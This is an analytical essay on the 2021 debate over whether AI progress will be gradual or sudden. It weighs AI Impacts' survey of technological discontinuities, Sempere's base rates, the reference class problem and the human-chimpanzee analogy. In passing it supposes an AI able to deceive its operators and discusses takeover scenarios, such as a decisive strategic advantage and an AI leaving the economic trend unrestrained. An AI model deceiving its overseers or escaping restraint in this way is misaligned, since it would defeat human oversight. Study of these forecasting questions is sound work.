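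Chip printing is a more recent example. Manufacturers use light to print circuits, and shorter wavelengths allow finer patterns. They spent more than two decades developing machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, about a fourteenth of the 193 nanometres they had been using. TSMC began mass production with it in 2019 and said that the new process fitted 15 to 20% more transistors into the same area than the older version. By then engineers had improved printing with the older light so much, for instance by printing one layer in several passes, that a radically new method was only slightly better at first.

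This example supports Yudkowsky's claim that large innovations can lie behind a smooth curve. It gives even stronger support to Christiano's view of how new methods usually arrive, because the industry adopted this one as soon as it was marginally better. The method also took an enormous amount of work to develop, so it wasn't the kind of large, easy gain that would have surprised him.

Cotra thought that extrapolating from past software trends already allows for new ideas. Those trends include the gains from earlier inventions such as the Transformer, so extending them assumes more inventions of that kind. Her argument works if future ideas come about as often as past ones and improve software by about as much. But Yudkowsky still expected one or a few ideas to bring much larger gains, and the trends cannot rule this out because they reflect only past ideas.

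### From smooth inputs to sudden effects

A technology's effects can change abruptly while its performance improves steadily, because the two are linked by a further relationship:

growth of the effect per year = effect of one more unit of performance × units of performance gained per year

Moore's law concerns only the last term. The first is small for most improvements and can be enormous near a threshold.

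Steady improvement in processors gave home computers a sudden new ability to play MP3s, which are compressed music files. In the early 1990s a typical machine was too slow. A processor that needs 1.5 seconds to unpack one second of music cannot play a song without interruption, while one that needs 0.9 seconds can. If speed doubles every two years, processors get from the first speed to the second in about eighteen months. The effect on record companies came later and more slowly. Napster, which let people share MP3s, appeared in 1999, and American sales of recorded music roughly halved over the following decade or so.

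Anyone who knew how much computing power it took to unpack the file could have predicted when home computers would play it. Yudkowsky thought people had a poor record of predicting surprising news from grand trends, but he made an exception for cases like this, where a graph is steady, forecasters know what a threshold on it corresponds to, and the threshold is fairly close. With AI, researchers could extend the curve for a model's accuracy in predicting text, but nobody knew at what point on it a model would be able to do research or deceive its operators.

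Some effects stay smooth because something pulls them back to the trend. In the log by Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky gave world output as an example. He argued that an AI that built its own advanced technology could leave the trend because nothing would push it back. On this view, a long record of smooth economic growth offers little reassurance about such an AI, because regulators, customers and competitors kept that growth smooth and would not restrain the AI.

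Research inputs may not keep growing smoothly either. Chip companies increased their research effort by about 7% a year, and they had to find and train people to do it. If AI systems could do the research, effort could grow as fast as companies could build computers to run them, or faster if the systems became more efficient. Shulman expected this feedback to produce wild acceleration. Steady past progress is therefore compatible with a very fast takeoff, even on a gradualist's assumptions.

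Christiano came close to saying that his disagreement with Yudkowsky might not be about the shape of the curves. In the follow-up log by Christiano and colleagues, he suggested that progress may always be "kind of lumpy", which he would call pretty smooth and Yudkowsky would call pretty lumpy. They could agree about every graph of chips or bridges and still disagree about AGI if Yudkowsky thought ordinary lumps would be enough to set off a fast takeoff and Christiano thought they would only produce ordinary lumps in the things people care about.

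## Does the rarity of jumps favour gradual progress?

How rare jumps look depends partly on how one counts them. AI Impacts calculated several rates of large, robust discontinuities in its 38 trends, ranging from a fraction of 1% to 32%. All of these rates are fair summaries of the same data, so a gradualist can cite a low rate to call jumps rare, and someone who expects a fast takeoff can cite a high one to call them fairly ordinary.

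### Several true rates from one survey

| Measure, for large, robust discontinuities | All trends | Trends with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Share of trends that had one | 32% | 100% |
| Share of new data points | 1.4% | 4.9% |
| Number per trend per year | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Share of total progress, on average | 14% | 38% |

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had a large, robust discontinuity at some point. But some of the trends cover thousands of years, which gave them a long time in which to jump. The yearly rate works out at about one jump per trend every thousand years. Over 20 years, this gives:

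chance of at least one jump = 1 − (1 − 0.001)²⁰ ≈ 2%

So someone who knew only that AI was one more trend of this kind could use AI Impacts' findings to put the chance of a century-sized jump in the next 20 years at about 2%. In the same findings, nearly a third of such trends jump at some point.

The yearly rate also depends on how it is calculated. The figure of 0.001, or 0.1% a year, is an average over trends, so a trend that lasts a hundred years counts as much as one that lasts five thousand. Dividing by the total years across all trends instead gives a rate of around 0.02% a year, because a few very old trends contribute most of the years but have few known records. At that rate, the chance of a jump over 20 years is about 0.4%.

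The jumps make up a much larger share of progress than of data points because they are so big. Suppose engineers break a record 100 times, adding one unit 99 times and 16 units once. The big jump is 1% of the records, but it adds 16 of the 115 units, or 14% of the progress.

This matters if the danger from AI begins at one particular level of ability. In the example, a level picked at random has a 14% chance of lying inside the big step, where the record would pass it in a single leap. Grace reads her own 14% as the chance that a given level of progress arrives in a large jump. Shulman conceded something similar in the late September log by Christiano and colleagues. He thought AI was disproportionately likely to cross a given milestone during a jump or an unusually easy stretch of research, but he still expected most crossings to happen at other times.

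Of these rates, the 14% is probably the closest to what Yudkowsky and Christiano were arguing about, which was how AI would cross one important line. Using it means assuming that the line is no more likely to lie inside a jump than anywhere else. Yudkowsky would reject that assumption, because he thinks a threshold at that line causes the jump.

The yearly rate also treats the chance of a jump as depending only on how much time passes, whatever people are doing. If each new record has a 1.4% chance of being a large jump, then 20 records have about a 25% chance of including one. Builders took thousands of years to set 20 records for height, while AI researchers can set 20 on their benchmarks within months. It would be wrong to apply the 1.4% to each of those, because records set so often are usually small improvements. Still, the gap between 2% and 25% shows how much the estimate depends on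 whether one counts years or records.

Jumps also tend to coincide with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Grace noticed that 15 of the 38 trends had at least one fairly sharp change in their growth rate, and that in 14 of those 15, such a change coincided with a discontinuity. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect more fast progress soon afterwards.

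### Trends chosen because they might jump

The researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to jump, so all of these rates are probably too high for technology in general, though it is hard to tell by how much. For example, if just one trend in 20 has ever made a large jump, but people are nine times as likely to suggest a trend that has, the survey would include nine trends with jumps for every 19 without. Jumps would turn up in 9 cases out of 28, or 32%, even though the true rate is 5%.

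Nobody knows how strong the preference for jumpy trends was, so AI Impacts offers its rates only as a loose upper bound. The bound also covers only what the survey could measure. This excludes new abilities with no older counterpart for comparison, such as powered flight in 1903.

An older review by AI Impacts had put the default chance of any particular large jump at "quite low". By April 2020, Grace had come to think jumps were more common than she had believed, though still not very common. She had earlier taken the difficulty of finding good examples as a sign that few existed. Then the team received better suggestions and found discontinuities where it was not especially looking for them. So work on the survey that the gradualists relied on in 2021 had moved Grace, its lead author, slightly away from their view.

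### Fifty technologies from a ready-made list

One way around the selection problem is to start from a list that someone made for another purpose. Nuño Sempere had recognized the problem in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, his study of ships and journeys around the world. He had heard about the *Great Eastern* because it was surprising, so it was weak evidence about base rates, and he suggested going through Wikipedia's lists of scientific and engineering fields instead.

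For *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Sempere (2020) took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, read about each one, mostly in its Wikipedia article, and judged for himself whether its progress had ever jumped. He thought that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one, and 18 probably had none. He called 12 of the discontinuities "big" (24% of the list), including those in aviation, printing, radar and transistors.

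He then guessed that about a third of the 12 would pass AI Impacts' tests for a large, robust discontinuity, which leaves 4 out of 50, or 8%. He suspected that these tests were too strict because they exclude real jumps that lack good data. For instance, AI Impacts did not count the fall in book prices after Gutenberg.

Sempere's list is a better sample than AI Impacts' collection, but his measurements are much weaker. He fitted no trends, and he worried that his interest in discontinuities would make him see too many. His treatment of transistors suggests he was right to worry. He counted the MOSFET, the type of transistor that later made dense chips possible, as a discontinuity because it was much better for miniaturization, but he acknowledged that it was worse than the existing type in its first few years. Christiano expects this pattern, in which a new method starts out slightly worse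 and wins after further work.

A commenter who had worked on AI Impacts' survey replied that even 4 out of 50 might be too high. The survey's 32% is the share of promising candidates that passed all the later tests, whereas Sempere had estimated how many technologies look promising. Multiplying the two gives about 8%, in line with his guess. AI Impacts had investigated seven of the technologies he rated as big, and three had passed, which on its own would push the estimate up a little. But many items on the list are whole fields, like robotics. A broad field can easily contain one jump even if jumps are very rare among the technologies within it, so the rate for a single technology could be far lower.

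Sempere (2020), in *Techprior database broad vs specific categories*, followed up this objection by sorting his list into broad and narrow subjects. Big discontinuities were equally common in both, at 24%, though broad subjects had more medium-sized ones. The result counts somewhat against the objection, but the groups had only 21 and 29 subjects, so the comparison could easily have missed a real difference.

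The commenter also thought AI might be one of the broad fields, in which case the higher rate would apply. But then many of its jumps would hardly matter for safety. The commenter thought a sudden advance in diagnosing cancer would be much less worrying than one in predicting geopolitics.

Sempere also converted his count into a yearly rate. For technologies with a big discontinuity, the discontinuity came after an average of 88 years, counted from 1750 or from the start of the technology if that was later. This suggests a chance of roughly 1% a year for a technology that jumps at all. He estimates that about one technology in ten does, which brings the overall rate down to 0.1% a year, the same as AI Impacts' figure. The agreement is partly luck, since AI Impacts' rate for trends that do jump is only 0.2% a year. That rate is lower than Sempere's largely because many of AI Impacts' trends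 start long before 1750.

For AI, Sempere raised the chance of a large, robust discontinuity to 30%. If one is going to happen, he put the chance at perhaps 2% a year. Together, these estimates imply a chance of about 10% over 20 years, five times the figure implied by the survey's average. He said he had not reached these numbers in a principled way, so they are best read as one forecaster's intuition.

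His readers raised two points that make any such number hard to apply to AI. One reader considered a secret American project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which by then would have cost about $1 trillion, when the largest known AI projects cost around $100 million. AI projects were growing so fast that this ten-thousand-fold leap would have been slightly less than four years ahead of trend. The reader found that reassuring because it makes a discontinuity in investment unlikely. It would be equally fair to conclude that a cut-off of a hundred years, or even ten, is a poor way to look for dangerous surprises in such a fast-moving field.

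The other reader observed that a jump in any strategically important ability could matter, so people would not have to name the dangerous one in advance. If ten such abilities each had an independent 2% chance of jumping within 20 years, the chance of at least one jump would be about 18%. Abilities of the same AI model are hardly independent, so the real figure would be lower, but still above 2%.

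### Smoother progress in what people want

The survey also allows a rough test of the gradualists' claim that progress is smoothest where many people are trying to improve something. AI Impacts distinguished features, which are good qualities that fall well short of the whole purpose, such as the size of a ship, from performance proxies, which roughly measure the purpose itself, such as the cotton a worker can clean in a day. It also separated products that people use from technical quantities like the energy of particles in an accelerator. These counts include discontinuities that were not robust:

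| Type of metric | Trends | With a discontinuity of ten years or more | With a large discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product features | 16 | 13 | 11 |
| Technical features | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Product performance proxies | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| All other types | 8 | 1 | 1 |

Large discontinuities appeared in 11 of the 16 product features and none of the six performance proxies, as the gradualists would predict. But if 39% of all performance proxies had a large discontinuity, a sample of only six would still contain none about 5% of the time (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05), so the 95% upper bound on the true rate is 39%. The share among all 38 trends was also 39%, so these six proxies by themselves are too few to show that performance jumps less often than other things do.

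The difference between performance proxies and product features is harder to dismiss. The two groups contain 22 trends, 11 of which had a large discontinuity, but none of the six performance proxies did. If the type of metric made no difference, this would happen only about 0.6% of the time. Four of the product features are overlapping records for tall structures, and counting them as one trend raises the figure to about 2%.

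The result also depends on how the researchers classified their metrics. AI Impacts counted no large discontinuities among performance proxies. That count evidently leaves out the doubtful thousand-year jumps of two early cotton gins, although AI Impacts itself gives cotton cleaned per day as an example of a performance proxy. AI Impacts must also have classed the speed of a message across the Atlantic as a feature, although speed was the main reason for laying a telegraph cable. On balance, the table moderately supports the gradualists' claim, but Grace still lists as an open question whether trends jump less when people put more effort directly into improving them.

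### The two arguments side by side

The gradualists' argument from history has this form:

1. Large jumps are rare among past technologies.
2. Advanced AI is a typical draw from those technologies.
3. So a large jump in advanced AI is unlikely.

The fast-takeoff side's argument runs differently:

1. Large jumps have happened, as with nuclear weapons.
2. If a general law forbade such jumps, they would not have happened.
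3. So no general law forbids a large jump in AI.

The fast-takeoff argument is sound, but it shows only that a jump is possible, which Christiano had never denied. A single jump in 1945 is compatible with the chance of a jump in AI being one in three or one in a thousand.

The gradualists' argument yields a probability only if AI is a typical technology. The survey provides no evidence for that premise, and Yudkowsky and Bensinger both rejected it. Even if the premise is granted, "unlikely" could mean 2%, 14% or 32%, depending on the question.

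Shah used the argument to set a starting probability. In the follow-up log by Christiano and colleagues, he supposed that one in 20 past technologies had made the relevant kind of jump, and so began with a chance of about 5% that AI would. He compared this to hearing a randomly generated claim that a woman named Alice has a fake skeleton hidden in her home. Someone who knows nothing else about Alice should give the claim a probability below 10%, but should raise it a great deal on learning that she runs a haunted house every Halloween. Shah assumed the 5% for the sake of argument, though it is within the range that the survey and Sempere's count allow.

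Bensinger's objection in the same log was mainly to the gradualists' confidence. He could understand someone who gave Yudkowsky's kind of future a 25% chance and who thought it absurd for Yudkowsky to be 90% sure. But he was puzzled by how the AI industry's efficiency could lower the chance of AGI arriving out of the blue to 5%.

### Whether a leap would be a coincidence

Shulman had a further reason to think a huge leap unlikely. He already expected AI to speed up its own progress near the end. In the log by Christiano and colleagues, he said that for AGI also to arrive through an unprecedented algorithmic leap, with no weaker predecessors, would take a "separate, additional miracle" at exactly the same time. He thought this scenario should therefore be considered much less likely.

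The penalty is easy to estimate if the two events are unrelated. Suppose the acceleration lasts three years and large leaps come at the survey's average rate of 0.1% a year. The chance of a leap during those three years is then 0.3%. But if AI speeds up research tenfold, the three years contain 30 years of research at the ordinary pace, and the chance rises to about 3%. Sempere similarly warned that his rates might apply only while humans do the research.

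If the leap itself starts the acceleration, it is no coincidence that the two happen together. Yudkowsky's threshold works this way, because one change in design lets an AI improve itself, which makes progress take off. Shulman's penalty then no longer applies, but his view still poses a problem for Yudkowsky, because if ordinary systems are already speeding up AI research, the leap has to come before that gradual process reaches the same level of ability.

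### Rare jumps and rare domination

In the follow-up log by Christiano and colleagues, Bensinger gave a description of history that he guessed everyone would accept. He thought real history looks more like a well-designed video game, in which players gain small advantages and move up gradually. A character at level 100 easily beats one at level 1, but no single level makes anyone a god to those just below it. He contrasted this with a world in which people keep finding cheat codes. Each code would make its first user an invincible emperor until others learned it, and after some fifty quiet years somebody would find another.

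This is a claim about power, which AI Impacts did not measure. A reader of Sempere's post asked whether progress in large ships was continuous from the Aztecs' point of view. European ships had improved over centuries, but the Aztecs encountered the result suddenly, in 1519. Disease and the Spaniards' local allies also did much to bring about the conquest that followed. Even so, the example shows how gradual progress can give one group an enormous advantage over another that has not shared in it.

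AI Impacts considers it arguable that a decisive strategic advantage would require a large discontinuity. This is plausible if rivals start close together and can copy one another, as gradualists expect of AI companies. It becomes less plausible the faster all the rivals progress. If AI progress sped up enough, a lead of a few months could give as much advantage as a lead of centuries once did, even without a break in the trend.

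### How much evidence the fast-takeoff side needs

The rarity of jumps does favour gradual progress as a starting point, and one can put a rough number on how much. Suppose somebody finds evidence that would be six times as likely to exist if AI were going to jump as if it were not. That evidence multiplies the odds of a jump by six. The table gives the strength of evidence that would raise each starting chance to 50%:

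| Starting chance | Where it comes from | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | The survey's yearly rate, over 20 years | 49 to 1 |
| 5% | Shah's assumption | 19 to 1 |
| 14% | The survey's share of progress | 6 to 1 |
| 32% | The survey's share of trends | 2 to 1 |

Evidence of 6 to 1 is not extraordinary, but it would be hard for an analogy to provide evidence as strong as 49 to 1. Yudkowsky thought the difference between humans and chimpanzees was very strong evidence about what a small change in a mind can do. Shah knew of nothing about AI that should move his estimate far from 5%.

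## Which past cases is advanced AI comparable to?

The gradualists' argument from history depends on treating AI as a typical technology. Christiano and Shah grouped AI with earlier inventions that many people worked to improve. Yudkowsky and Bensinger grouped it with human evolution, the only process known to have produced minds that can do science. Gradual progress is the natural expectation only under the first grouping, so the two sides spent much of September 2021 arguing over how to choose between them.

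### The reference class problem

The logician John Venn described the same difficulty in the nineteenth century. He imagined that living in Madeira harmed nine in ten English people but helped nine in ten people with tuberculosis. Both figures could be true, yet John Smith, an Englishman with tuberculosis, would then have a 90% chance of harm as an Englishman and a 90% chance of benefit as someone with tuberculosis.

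Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and they often treat it as a defect of the theory that defines a probability as a frequency within some group. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that it also affects rival theories, at least those informative enough to guide decisions. His partial solution is to make every probability relative to a condition. John Smith then has one chance of benefiting given that he is English and another given that he has tuberculosis, and the two do not conflict. Hájek conceded that this does not settle which probability Smith should use to decide whether to board the ship.

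Smith could ask what happened to other English patients in Madeira. A narrower class of patients would resemble him more closely but have fewer members, and a class that matched him in every respect would contain only him. For AGI, a class that matches in every respect has no members at all.

Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023) quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's advice to try several reference classes and think harder if their statistics disagree. The classes used in the takeoff debate disagree badly. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, argue that statistical tools can greatly reduce the problem of choosing a class for someone who makes many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for a single case. An insurer can compare thousands of forecasts with what happened and correct the classes that did badly, but nobody can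 do that for AI takeoff because it is a single case.

Yudkowsky and Hanson had argued about this sixteen years before the dialogues. Forecasters take the "outside view" when they predict from the statistics of similar cases and set aside the details of the case in hand. Yudkowsky (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, objected that the method needs data close to repeated independent draws from the same process, and that no past situation was similar enough to AI. He wrote that people offered analogies instead, and tended to choose them after deciding what the answer ought to be. Hanson (2005), replying under the same title, saw no need for such a strict condition. He also suggested looking at cases in which someone had predicted an event supposedly unlike anything before it. That class would include H. G. Wells, who described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, but also a great many people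 whose predictions were wrong.

In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky complained that people used the phrase "outside view" to cut off debate. He thought only something like a series of replicated experiments directly on the question could justify stopping there. He used the term "reference class tennis" for debates in which each side answers the other's reference class with one of its own. He accepted the outside view for predicting how long Christmas shopping will take, where a dozen earlier cases resemble the new one as closely as they resemble each other.

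Advanced AI might be comparable to the past cases in AI Impacts' survey because those cases are so varied. A pyramid and a superconductor have so little in common that AI may be no more different from either than they are from each other. But if the cases vary that much, there is little reason to think that a single rate of jumps applies to all of them.

People also came to use "outside view" for much looser reasoning, such as picking a few analogies and weighing them by intuition. Forecasters have good evidence for the narrower method, which uses statistics from a well-defined class of past cases, but that evidence does not apply to comparisons between AI and solar panels or the Wright Flyer.

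### Two sets of comparable cases

In the follow-up log by Christiano and colleagues, Christiano described his method as the simplest thing in the world. He expects progress in a field to resemble that field's past, and technology in general to resemble past technology. So his closest comparison for advanced AI is past machine learning, which has many benchmarks, followed by the larger and looser class of all other technologies.

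Yudkowsky replied that natural selection, humans and AGI "form an obvious set with each other", but added that they differ too much, and supply too little data, for a proper outside view. Both existing members of the set transformed the planet, but a rate of two out of two is useless as a forecast. Yudkowsky used the human case to show what is possible, not to make a forecast. He said that, on his own theory, AGIs resemble one another far more than they resemble people or the makers of aeroplanes.

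Christiano asked why the set left out modern AI and *Homo erectus*, or even chimpanzees. He thought the various animals differed mostly in degree, as did present and future AI. Including *Homo erectus* would change the comparison, because the species made stone tools for well over a million years without affecting the planet anywhere near as much as modern humans have.

Yudkowsky had made the opposite complaint two weeks earlier, in his log with Christiano. He thought Christiano's essay excluded each jump as belonging to the wrong reference class but included highly competitive manufacturing industries without argument. Both complaints are fair. Each man based his choice of comparable cases on his view of how intelligence works, so that choice could not serve as independent evidence for the view.

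### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky's argument depends more on the comparison between humans and chimpanzees than on any invention. Their lineages separated roughly six or seven million years ago. Human brains are about three times as large as chimpanzee brains but have much the same layout. Yudkowsky estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95% of humans' "brain tech" and less than 10% of their impact.

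He also argued from how evolution works. Natural selection adds a few genes at a time, and it favoured those that helped our ancestors chip handaxes, carry water and outwit each other. Nobody's survival depended on metallurgy or nuclear physics, yet the resulting brains were capable of both. He concluded that some fairly small addition to a chimpanzee-like mind must make it able to learn many subjects at once, and that AI researchers might come across an equivalent.

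Christiano had already addressed the example of evolution in his 2018 essay. He argued that evolution was not selecting for usefulness, so chimpanzees may be bad at science partly because nothing ever selected them for it. AI developers are trying to build useful systems, so they should get weak but general ones early. Yudkowsky agreed that the curve should look somewhat different when people aim for generality. But he thought Christiano had concluded that AI development will be smooth just because it differs from evolution, without any knowledge to support that step.

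Others replied that the change was cultural. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on AI risk, summarized the view in the follow-up log, saying that human brains merely reached a threshold at which people could accumulate culture, and that this culture led to the spaceships. The dates fit this view. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago and writing about 5,000, with no comparable change in the brain. Some experiments fit it too. In 2007 the psychologist Esther Herrmann and colleagues reported that children aged two and a half did about as well as chimpanzees on puzzles about space, quantity and cause, but far better at learning from others. But the children had already spent two years among people who talk and teach, so the comparison does not cleanly separate the effects of brains from those of upbringing.

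Shulman made a similar argument in the late September log by Christiano and colleagues. He doubted that the history of human brains is strong evidence of a fundamental improvement in "software", because larger brains and increasing selection for thinking, communication and culture could explain it.

The cultural explanation still involves a threshold. A technique dies out if each person who knows it passes it on to slightly fewer than one other person on average, and spreads if the average is slightly more than one, as in a chain reaction. A small difference in the ability to learn from others could therefore have produced the whole difference between how chimpanzees live and how we live.

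AI may already be past that threshold, since language models learn from a large share of what people have written down. If culture explains the human leap, the leap gives less reason to expect another one in AI. But AI systems can share what they learn by copying files, whereas a person needs years to learn a trade, so AI knowledge might accumulate far faster than human knowledge did. Tallinn thought it was important to explore how "thick" culture is, that is, whether an AGI might soon leave human culture behind and reason directly from physics or remain dependent on that culture for at least a decade.

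The two men also disagreed about how to convert evolutionary time into research time. Yudkowsky said that humans took 10,000 years to go from mediocre at improving their mental tools to barely able to build AI, and that this is an eyeblink for evolution. He converted it to a month between an AI that is mediocre at improving itself and one that is great at it. He gave no calculation, but a simple one gives a similar figure. Ten thousand years is about 0.15% of the time since the lineages split, and 0.15% of the 65 years between the first AI conference in 1956 and the dialogues is about five weeks.

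Christiano did not accept this kind of conversion. He thought culture overtook biological evolution when the two were about equally fast, and he expected AI to overtake human researchers in the same way, at a pace humans had already reached. His best guess was that early humans needed a few hundred thousand years to take off, roughly the time evolution needed to improve their cognition noticeably, because a smarter successor would have overtaken them if they had been slower. He was much less sure about early humans than about AI, and Yudkowsky found it absurd that hominid intelligence could ever have been exactly as fast as evolution.

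The human case is strong evidence that a mind can gain a wide range of abilities from a modest change in design. It provides little evidence about how often this happens, partly because only a species that had gained such abilities could be discussing the question.

### What ship sizes have to do with an algorithm

Bensinger asked why other inventions should matter at all. Suppose that one universe has an algorithm, within reach of today's researchers, that can do science as well as a person without enormous computing power, and another universe does not. Bensinger saw no reason why ships, bridges or explosives should have a jumpier history in the first universe than in the second. If their history is the same in both, we cannot learn from it which universe we live in.

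Yudkowsky strongly agreed. He imagined Shulman and Christiano near the dawn of the hominids, gathering statistics that would be right about every species except humans. They might measure how fast earlier species had adapted to new temperatures, or compare how high each species could fly to judge how surprising it would be if one left the atmosphere.

Cotra thought this misunderstood the survey. She saw it as asking how often people who put a lot of resources into improving something find an innovation that beats the baseline by a wide margin. Nobody was using it to forecast how much mature AI would matter, which Christiano agreed would be a great deal. For the survey's question, bridges and AI only need to be alike in that people are trying hard to improve them. A gradualist would want that question answered, but it describes only part of what AI Impacts measured, since the survey also included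 cases like the altitude record, which hardly anyone was competing for when the German army built the Paris Gun.

The participants proposed several links that might answer Bensinger. One is a bias in human forecasting. If people keep expecting leaps that never come, they should distrust their expectation of a leap in AI. Richard Ngo, a researcher at OpenAI, suggested that history might show people overestimating the difference between old and new technologies. Testing this requires a record of what people predicted, but AI Impacts recorded what happened. The predictions that appear in these cases often err the other way. Physicists thought the atomic bomb impossible a few years before it existed, and Wilbur Wright said flight was fifty years away. Bensinger thought that someone in 1800 wondering about nuclear weapons would learn more from even very uncertain physics than from weighing one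 possible bias against another.

Bensinger himself suggested that past breakthroughs and AGI might be linked by how tractable the world is. If nature's principles were easy to understand and exploit, history would contain more world-shattering breakthroughs, and the arrival of humans and of AGI would both have larger effects. Our world looks much less tractable than that, so even an AGI built on some secret method might achieve less than one would fear. Ngo endorsed the argument, though more weakly than he thought Christiano did. The argument bears more on what an AGI could do once it existed than on how suddenly it would appear. And because the historical record comes entirely from human inventors, it cannot show whether nature is hard for any mind to exploit or only for minds like ours.

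Ngo added a third possible link, the competitiveness of innovation. If several groups usually pursue the same improvement, the leader will rarely be far ahead. This is probably the best of the proposed links, because it depends on people and money, and the same kinds of people and money now drive AI. But competitors can only act on what they know. Bensinger pointed out that even in a perfectly efficient market, undiscovered facts of physics can still surprise people.

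Shulman argued that curves like Moore's law are smooth because they average many small ideas. This applies to AGI only if the ideas not yet discovered are like those already found, and Yudkowsky denied that they are.

Ngo also thought that history could show how rare great leaps of insight are. If they are rare, and some route to AGI does not need one, people will probably find that route first. Bensinger replied that this is practically no evidence about how powerful the result will be. Someone in 1800 might correctly guess that people would take the easier of two routes to a nuclear weapon and still have no idea how large the explosion would be. The two points are compatible, since Ngo's is about how people will reach AGI, not how powerful it will be.

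Shah thought one could use the pattern without knowing its cause. He asked Bensinger to suppose that, in many fields, new discoveries almost never have an immediate impact. Shah would conclude that there is probably some unknown reason for the pattern, and expect it to hold for AI until something suggests otherwise, rather than treat each field as a separate matter. Bensinger accepted this form of argument as valid, but would have been surprised if it was strong enough to make a sudden AGI look absurd.

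### The superbomb forecast of 1800

Bensinger thought such patterns deserve little weight. He imagined an alien who visits in 1800 and reveals that totally new physics will one day allow bombs powerful enough to destroy cities. Bensinger thought the history of boats and buildings would be almost no help in predicting whether the first such bomb would also ignite the atmosphere or otherwise destroy the Earth, because that depends on how the bomb works. Someone in 1800 might have had reason to suspect that the Earth would survive, but not to be confident of it.

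Shah was willing to start with the boats and buildings, and so with his assumed 5%. But he agreed that "totally new physics" was an important detail that should move the forecaster away from 5% and make the reference class harder to use.

Physicists later faced a version of this question during the Manhattan Project, when Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion might set off a runaway reaction in the air's nitrogen. His colleagues calculated that the reaction would lose energy too quickly to spread. Shah's starting figure pointed towards the right answer, but a 5% risk of destroying the Earth would have been far too high to accept, and only calculation could bring the estimate close to zero.

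Bensinger then explained that he was reasoning about AGI from a known case, not treating it as mysterious new physics. Something allowed humans to do biochemistry and particle physics, although neither was part of the environment in which they evolved, and he said AI would eventually generalize in a similar way. The equivalent prediction about bombs is that they will use processes like those in the Sun. He thought that anyone who knows the project amounts to "inventing a new human" should stop consulting the base rate for technologies. Continuing to use it would be like worrying that a bookshop might not have your book because most shops don't sell books.

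The bookshop example illustrates his point well, but it is an easier case than AGI. We know a lot about bookshops, so we can replace the rate for all shops with a rate for bookshops. If we discard the rate for all technologies, the only case we have to replace it with is a single species, humans.

Shah answered that a forecaster in 1800 might expect people to keep building bigger fires and bombs until one could destroy a city, with no sudden jump at that size. A forecaster who knew that the Sun could not be an ordinary fire should think a jump more likely. Nobody had shown this by 1800, but in the 1840s the German physician Julius Mayer calculated that a Sun made of burning coal would last only a few thousand years. His result gave people good reason to expect a source of energy far beyond any fuel, which a list of inventions could not have given them.

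Shah knew of nothing comparable for AI. He did not see why the human brain was different in kind from a convolutional network, a common design for recognizing images. He asked why human-level intelligence should be a turning point when nobody treats the first bridge longer than ten metres as one.

He answered Bensinger's complaint about irrelevant cases with a story about whether Alice has a fake skeleton at home. A stranger can point only to all the other people who don't have one, and is still right to doubt that Alice does. One could object that Bob and Carol are irrelevant and that the way to learn about Alice is to study her, but the stranger has no such information about her.

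### How far a special feature would move the estimate

Shah's 5% corresponds to odds of 1 to 19. Suppose AI turns out to have some feature that is ten times as likely if a jump is coming as it is if none is. The odds become 10 to 19:

chance of a jump = 10 ÷ (10 + 19) ≈ 34%

The same sum is easier to follow with invented counts. Imagine 400 technologies, of which 20 jumped. Half of those 20 had the feature, compared with 5% of the other 380:

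| | Jumped | Did not jump | Share that jumped |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the feature | 10 | 19 | 34% |
| Without the feature | 10 | 361 | 2.7% |
| All technologies | 20 | 380 | 5% |

In this case, studying the details of AI amounts to choosing a reference class for it. Learning that AI has the feature moves it from the class of 400 technologies to a class of 29. Someone who is sure that AI lacks the feature should lower their estimate from 5% to about 3%.

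The 10-to-1 ratio is only illustrative, and the historical cases are little help in measuring the real one. Among AI Impacts' ten large, robust events, nuclear weapons clearly relied on new physics and the Paris Gun clearly did not, but the first transatlantic telegraph cable could be classified either way. Evidence of 10 to 1 would raise a starting probability of 14%, the share of progress that came in such jumps, to 62%. Raising the probability from 5% to 90% would take evidence of 171 to 1.

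Shah and Bensinger could probably have agreed on this arithmetic, since they disagreed about whether AI belongs in the top row of the table. Shah's impression was that Yudkowsky considered general intelligence different in kind from what neural networks do, and that this might be the counterpart of totally new physics. Shah was unconvinced, but said that something of this kind felt like a crux, meaning that changing his mind about it could change his conclusion. By the end, he accepted that the history of technology would not be very useful if AGI were like the bomb of 1800. He still guessed that it was not, and was more confident of this if AGI was coming soon, presumably because that would leave less time to invent wholly new methods.

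### Steve Jobs's successor and the plausible start-ups

Each side also argued that the other's method failed on ordinary questions. Yudkowsky's example was Steve Jobs, who ran Apple until 2011. According to Yudkowsky, Jobs could not find a successor with 90% of his taste in design, even though he could offer almost unlimited money. Another founder had told Yudkowsky that he would gladly pay $100 million for someone who could do 80% of the founder's work. Yudkowsky had also spent years writing essays in the hope of setting many others on the path he had followed, and he judged that this effort had largely failed.

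Yudkowsky called the general idea the "Sparse World Hypothesis". Few people come close to matching the most exceptional ones, even among eight billion, perhaps because a person has to pass many thresholds at once before their skills start to build on each other. Humans are also extremely similar in design, and far more numerous than AGI projects will ever be. If the best humans still have no close rivals, Yudkowsky saw no reason to assume the leading AI project would have one.

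The story about Jobs is weak evidence. When Ngo asked for a source, Yudkowsky said he was recalling what the philosopher Nick Beckstead had told him in conversation. Ngo also noted that Apple's share price looked very healthy. The company was worth about $350 billion when Tim Cook took over in 2011 and more than $2 trillion by the time of the dialogues. A reader of the log suggested that another Jobs probably existed but would have been hard to identify and would have preferred to start their own company.

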